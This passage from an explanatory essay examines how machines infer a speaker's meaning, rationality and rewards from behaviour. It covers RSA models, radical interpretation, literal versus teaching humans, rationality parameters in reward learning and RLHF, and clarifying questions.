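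Having many speakers also helps if the child starts out with a little trust. Suppose she thinks that each speaker is independently 90% likely to be helpful and 10% likely to say the opposite of what is true. If ten speakers all call the small pin "small", the odds that they are all helpful are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If she starts out only 51% sure of each speaker, she needs about 100 of them to reach odds of 55 to 1. If she starts at exactly 50%, no number of speakers will help. A very weak normative assumption may therefore be enough, but she needs one. The calculation also assumes that speakers are independent, so it would mislead her if they were all joking together.

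Treating a referent as known also requires an assumption. When an adult points at a pin and says "small", the child has to guess that he is pointing at the pin and talking about its size, because pointing is also behaviour that needs interpreting. In an experiment, the researcher marks the object but still relies on participants to follow the instructions. Language therefore doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but it lets people replace large assumptions about a speaker with smaller ones they have less reason to doubt.

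### Belief, meaning and charity

Philosophers of language found a similar problem decades earlier, but in their version the speaker's beliefs were also unknown. If the flatmate says there are some cookies left when the jar is empty, her words may mean something unusual, or she may not have looked in the jar. In the RSA models above, the speaker knows the state by assumption, so this question does not arise.

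Donald Davidson's essay *Radical Interpretation* (1973) discusses a similar ambiguity. It imagines an interpreter who knows nothing about a community's language but can find out which sentences people hold true, and in what circumstances. People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. The interpreter could work out the meanings if he knew the beliefs, or the reverse, but he knows neither, so he has to infer both together.

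Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right about the world, by his own standards, and looks for meanings that make this so. If people say an unfamiliar sentence whenever it rains, he concludes that it means it is raining, rather than that it means the sun is out and they are always wrong. Davidson argued that this assumption couldn't turn out to be false, because if we couldn't find a way to interpret someone as mostly consistent and correct, we would have no reason to think that she had beliefs or was saying anything. Shah and colleagues' near-optimal start serves a similar purpose for a neural network, but they treat it as an assumption that may fail.

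David Lewis replied in 1974 with a paper also called *Radical Interpretation*. He imagines knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and asks what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis proposes several constraints on the answer. It should give Karl roughly the beliefs and desires that a person with his history ought to have, which restricts the reward. Karl's actions should make sense given those beliefs and desires, which restricts the planner. His words should mostly fit a convention of speaking truthfully. Unlike Davidson, Lewis prefers to settle Karl's beliefs and desires before interpreting his language.

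Lewis was confident that the right constraints would leave only the details open. If someone showed him two very different interpretations of Karl that both met every constraint perfectly, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is consistent with this, because it concerns an observer constrained only by the behaviour itself, or by behaviour and simplicity. It does show that other constraints would have to rule out the many interpretations these leave open.

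Newer papers on behaviour also treat belief as an unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews results from economics and computer science showing that choices alone can't reveal both preferences and beliefs. Knowing one makes the other easier to infer. For example, researchers can assume that a tennis server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, then study what the server believes about his chances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world, and examines what the agent might do in new situations given what remains unknown.

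Charity also depends on the interpreter, who judges which beliefs and desires are reasonable by his own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Two interpreters from different cultures could both be charitable to the same speaker and still disagree about what she meant.

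## Machines that assume the wrong kind of speaker

Suppose a machine fetches objects for the speaker in the four-word game. It has the recording that fitted every α from 0 upwards, in which "circle" and "green" are 24% each and "blue" and "square" are 26% each. Its designers have set α to 2, which implies that she means the blue square 77% of the times she says "blue", so the machine always fetches the blue square for that word. But she picks true words at random (α = 0) and usually means the blue circle when she says "blue", so the machine is right only 8% of those times. Recording more of her words will never reveal the error, because both values of α fit the same word frequencies.

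"Square" causes the same problem, and the two ambiguous words make up 52% of her speech. The table shows how often the machine fetches the right object across all four words.

| Machine assumes | Speaker has α = 0 | Speaker has α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 96% | 60% |
| α = 2 | 52% | 88% |

If the machine were told that the three objects were equally common, the wrong α would cause much less error. The blue square would be the best guess after "blue" at any α above 0, and only the probability assigned to that guess would be wrong. Most of the error comes from inferring both her carefulness and her favourite topics from the same words.

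### Literal and teaching humans

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare two opposite mistakes of this kind. In their example, a robot that already knows pavement is allowed watches a person walk to learn whether grass is allowed too. A literal human goes where she likes, so if grass is allowed, she walks on it half the time and on the pavement the other half. A teaching human knows that the robot is learning from her, so if grass is allowed, she always walks on it. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pragmatic robot assumes that she is teaching.

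Suppose she takes the pavement, and the robot started with even odds on whether grass is allowed. The literal robot now gives a ban on grass a probability of 2/3, while the pragmatic robot is certain of it. If she is literal and grass is allowed, the pragmatic robot has a 50% chance of drawing this false conclusion from her first walk. A literal robot watching a teaching human is only less sure than it could be, and it becomes surer with more walks, reaching odds of 32 to 1 in favour of a ban after five on the pavement.

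Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that holds for any task in which the human and the robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, it runs:

1. Teaching human, pragmatic robot
2. Teaching human, literal robot
3. Literal human, literal robot
4. Literal human, pragmatic robot

The proof has three steps. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teaching human, so it does at least as well with her as the literal robot does. The teaching human adapts her behaviour to the literal robot, which therefore does at least as well with her as with a literal human. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so the pairing of a pragmatic robot with a literal human ranks last.

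A designer who knew which kind of human the robot would meet could match the robot to her. The ranking matters when he can't find out, and he may not be able to tell from her behaviour. If grass really is forbidden, both kinds of human take the pavement every time. When the designer can't tell them apart, the literal robot has the better worst case, because its worst result comes with a literal human, and the pragmatic robot does no better with her. But the literal robot isn't necessarily better on average. If nine people in ten teach, and the pragmatic robot learns much more from them, a designer might reasonably accept poor results with the tenth.

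The human data support the literal robot more strongly than the theorem does. They come from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others were told that another person would watch their demonstration and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. These participants visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over them. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot inferred the rules less accurately from literal people than the literal robot did from teaching people. But the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pragmatic robot with people who were trying to teach.

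One reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it the way the model describes. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which the other 30% behaved literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so people must also differ from the model in other ways that the study did not identify.

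A more accurate model of people did not help the pragmatic robot either. An even blend of the two models predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but a robot that used the blend inferred the rules no better. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example in which one model makes nine observations four times as probable as another does. Yet inferring the hidden causes with the better predictor gives the true causes a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the worse one. (The paper prints the second figure with an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the comparison, but its tables give 0.148.) The better predictor is ahead because of an observation with only one possible cause, which can be inferred correctly with either model. Shah and colleagues' network had a similar problem, predicting an agent's moves well but learning useless rewards.

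### One rationality level for every kind of feedback

Robots can learn from more than demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many things a person does around a robot as noisy choices. Their method needs the set of options she chose from, and a rule that says which robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability of choosing option c is then

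P(c | r) ∝ exp(β · average reward of the behaviour c stands for)

A person who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do. An instruction stands for all the behaviours that fit it, weighted equally. If one behaviour has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the average reward of a true instruction is the literal listener's chance of picking the right behaviour. The person giving the instruction is then close to an RSA speaker, except that β multiplies this chance instead of its logarithm, and she sometimes says false things.

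The options a person is assumed to be choosing between are often a guess. If someone switches a robot off because they are going to bed, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion about its own behaviour. Researchers still use the approach, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback.

The formula also needs a value for β, and at the time researchers often left it at 1 or used one fixed value for everything. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) measured how much worse a robot does as a result. Simulated people gave feedback about routes through grids with four colours of tile by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes or stopping the robot. One learner used β = 1. A second first fitted β to 20 responses about known rewards, then used that value to infer an unknown reward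 from five more responses. A third had the correct model of the person. Each learner's score was its regret, which is 0 if the robot does as well as it would with the true reward and 1 if it does no better than moving at random.

In one test, the demonstrators were short-sighted and gave extreme rewards too much weight. Regret averaged 0.37 for the default, 0.11 for the fitted β and 0.05 for the correct model. Fitting this single parameter thus removed most of the regret, even though it describes neither bias. It did not help with demonstrators who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen, because their best-fitting β changed from one reward to another, so a value fitted on known rewards didn't carry over to others.

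Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who demonstrated routes using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from these demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people found easy. Fitting β helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study shows that the method can work outside simulation, but seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would usually be.

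Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate β to guess low. Suppose a person picks an option worth 1 less than the best one. Under the true reward, the probability of this mistake is at most 0.37 if β = 1 and at most 0.00005 if β = 10. A robot that assumes β = 10 will therefore nearly rule out the true reward after one such mistake. A robot that assumes too low a β draws weaker conclusions than it could, but if the person never errs, the true reward still fits her choices as well as any other reward does.

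This advice has limits. In one simulation, people were much better at comparisons (β = 10) than at demonstrations (β = 0.1), and a robot that assumed β = 1 for both chose its questions badly. The argument also takes the robot's prior over rewards as given, but the fetching machine has to infer what the speaker usually means from the same words, and a low guess for α can make it get that wrong too. If it assumes α = 0 when her α is 2, its accuracy is 60% instead of 88%.

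### The people who rate language models

Developers of language models use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators choose the better of two responses, and a reward model learns scores that explain their choices. An annotator with rationality β prefers response A to response B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Developers have usually given all annotators the same β, although some annotators are experts and others click at random to get paid sooner.

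Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate a separate β for each annotator along with the scores. As in inverse reinforcement learning, larger scores with smaller βs would fit the choices equally well, so they fix the average score at 0 and the typical size of the scores at 1. This convention doesn't affect comparisons between annotators. If one annotator prefers A to B by odds of 4 to 1 and another by 16 to 1, the second has twice the β of the first, whatever the scale.

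The convention doesn't determine the sign of β, which Shejole and colleagues allow to be negative, like the experts' trust parameters in the last section. The program therefore needs something more, such as a prior or a starting point that favours honest annotators, to infer that most annotators aren't choosing the worse response.

Giving each person a single β may also be too simple. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistical issues, notes that this model treats an annotator as equally reliable in every context. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead set β separately for each comparison. They use a language model to estimate the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice, and lower β as that probability rises. To test the method, they built training data in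 which the biased answer was preferred three times out of four.

Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses the sound one. If the judge assigns a β of 0.1 to each biased choice and 0.9 to the sound one, the sound answer outweighs the biased one by 0.9 to 0.3 at the start of training. If the judge mistakes which answer is biased, the wrong answer wins by an even larger margin. Horter and colleagues report that their trained models chose biased answers less often, even with an imperfect judge. But the smaller of their two judges got some types of bias systematically backwards, and they used 20 labelled examples of each type to correct it. The method replaces an assumption about annotators with one about the judge, which is easier to check as long as someone knows the right answers.

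Other papers consider different kinds of data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between two responses can't reveal the mix of preferences among types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that such choices can't determine both a response's average score and how much that score varies. It proposes measuring how often a response exceeds each of two fixed standards. For example, if the scores follow a bell curve, with 84% above 0 and 50% above 1, the average must be 1 and the standard deviation about 1.

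Many platforms check annotators with questions whose answers the platform already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) considers two models of an uncommitted annotator: one who sometimes answers carefully and sometimes at random, and one who always compares the responses but with a low β. On a question that a committed annotator gets right 90% of the time, both might score 70%. On a question that a committed annotator gets right 99.9% of the time, the annotator who sometimes answers at random scores 75% and the low-β annotator 93%. A platform that uses only questions of the same difficulty can't distinguish the two, and will misjudge one when the difficulty changes.

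### Language models as speakers and listeners

Engineers can also build the RSA formulas into a language model. *Wavelength* is a party game in which a speaker gives a clue to a number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as "hot" to "cold". "Early winter" might be the clue for 75. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested language models on 100 such problems, with and without RSA, setting α to 1. It compared the results with clues and guesses from 708 people.

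Adding RSA did not significantly improve the models' guesses. This may be because the models put nearly all their probability on a few numbers, which leaves little for RSA to change. Their guesses may also already reflect reasoning about the speaker, in which case the supposed literal listener isn't literal and RSA repeats that reasoning.

RSA did help models give clues. The model proposed 32 clues for each number and favoured those that would lead a simulated listener to guess that number. The table shows the average error of guesses based on the clues Qwen3 32B gave when prompted to answer directly.

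| Who guesses | Plain clues | Clues chosen with RSA | Human clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Llama3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 9.0 |

With human listeners, RSA improves the model's clues about half as much as in the first row, and people's clues are still better. The first row alone would suggest that RSA makes the model better than people at giving clues. The model chose its clues for a simulated listener that resembles a language model more than a person. Here the speaker has the wrong idea of the listener, which is the reverse of the fetching machine's mistake.

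A speaker who leaves things out also relies on listeners to fill them in. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested whether people do this for a machine. 114 people watched 24 changing numbers from four drones and clicked on any that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told them about most or only a few of the coming problems. For some participants, a voice assistant announced each problem in full ("drone 3, battery low"), in the order the problems arose, until it ran out of time. For others, an RSA-based planner chose which problems to mention and when, and shortened the alert to "battery low" if the briefing had already mentioned drone 3. A full alert takes 1.5 to 3 times as long to say as a short one.

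People understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones. With the planner, they also found more problems, found them sooner, and rated the assistant helpful more often, without reporting more mental effort. This is good evidence that such an assistant can be useful, but weaker evidence that people reason about why it left out a word. Someone who expects drone 3's battery to fail can interpret "battery low" from that expectation alone, as a literal listener would. The planner also chose the order of the alerts, so its advantage didn't come only from brevity.

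In earlier simulations, the planner had helped well-briefed listeners most, but the real participants gained most when they had been told little. The planner also had an unusual advantage because the experimenters controlled the briefings and so knew roughly what each participant expected. Outside the laboratory, an assistant that overestimates what its user knows might say "battery low" to somebody who doesn't know which drone it means. As another reason for caution, Das and colleagues mention a previous study in which people read less into an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT, even though they rated ChatGPT as highly capable.

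### Asking the user

When a request is unclear, a machine can ask the speaker what she meant. *PLEASQLARIFY* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) presents a system that does this for database searches. A user might type "What products do we sell?" and expect a list of names, while the system favours showing every column in the table, and she doesn't know that she needs to rule this out. Such misunderstandings are common even between people. In a set of 2,459 conversations in which users asked human experts to write database queries, 31.9% contained a request that needed clarification.

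The system generates many queries, groups those that do similar things, and asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. If four interpretations are equally likely, a question that splits them evenly gives one bit of information, while a question that separates one from the other three gives about 0.8 bits. Each answer removes the interpretations that don't fit it. In a study with twelve participants, Chan and colleagues found that the system helped users notice interpretations they hadn't considered.

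This method also makes assumptions about the speaker. The right query must be among the candidates, and the formula treats every answer as correct. If a user answers each question correctly 95% of the time, the right query has only a 77% chance of remaining after five questions. The interface shows how each answer changes the result, so the user may notice a mistake, but a system that lowered the probability of rejected queries instead of eliminating them could recover more easily.

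### What each remedy assumes

The fetching machine from the start of this section can use any of four remedies.

| Remedy | Result for the fetching machine | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a careless speaker (α = 0) | 96% right if she is random, 60% if α = 2 | Overrating speakers is the worse mistake |
| Keep α = 0 and α = 2 open | Fetches the circle after "blue", but expects to be right only 58% of the time | The true speaker is among the candidates |
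| Calibrate on marked objects | About 13 descriptions of the circle or green square usually identify a random speaker | She is as careful in daily life as in the test |
| Ask what she meant | Three answers of "the circle" favour α = 0 by 64 to 1 | Her answers are correct and worth the interruption |

A low default needs no extra data, but in this case it protects the machine only slightly, raising its worst result from 52% to 60%. Keeping both speakers as possibilities doesn't by itself improve the machine's choices, and they still depend on the odds its designers gave the two speakers, which in this case were even.

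Calibration and asking both supply the missing information about which object the speaker meant. Calibration is harder to arrange when the unknown is a reward, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge, because someone has to pursue a goal that isn't their own. People may also take more care when they know they are being tested, and then the machine will overestimate α in ordinary use.

Asking questions works best for a machine that allows for several kinds of speaker. Suppose each question annoys the speaker 30% as much as a wrong object would. A machine that assumes α = 2 calculates a 23% chance of being wrong after "blue", so it doesn't ask. A machine that treats both speakers as equally likely calculates a 42% chance, so it asks, and after a few answers it usually has enough information about her to stop asking. The first machine never gets those answers, so with a random speaker it keeps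 fetching the wrong object 92% of the time she says "blue".
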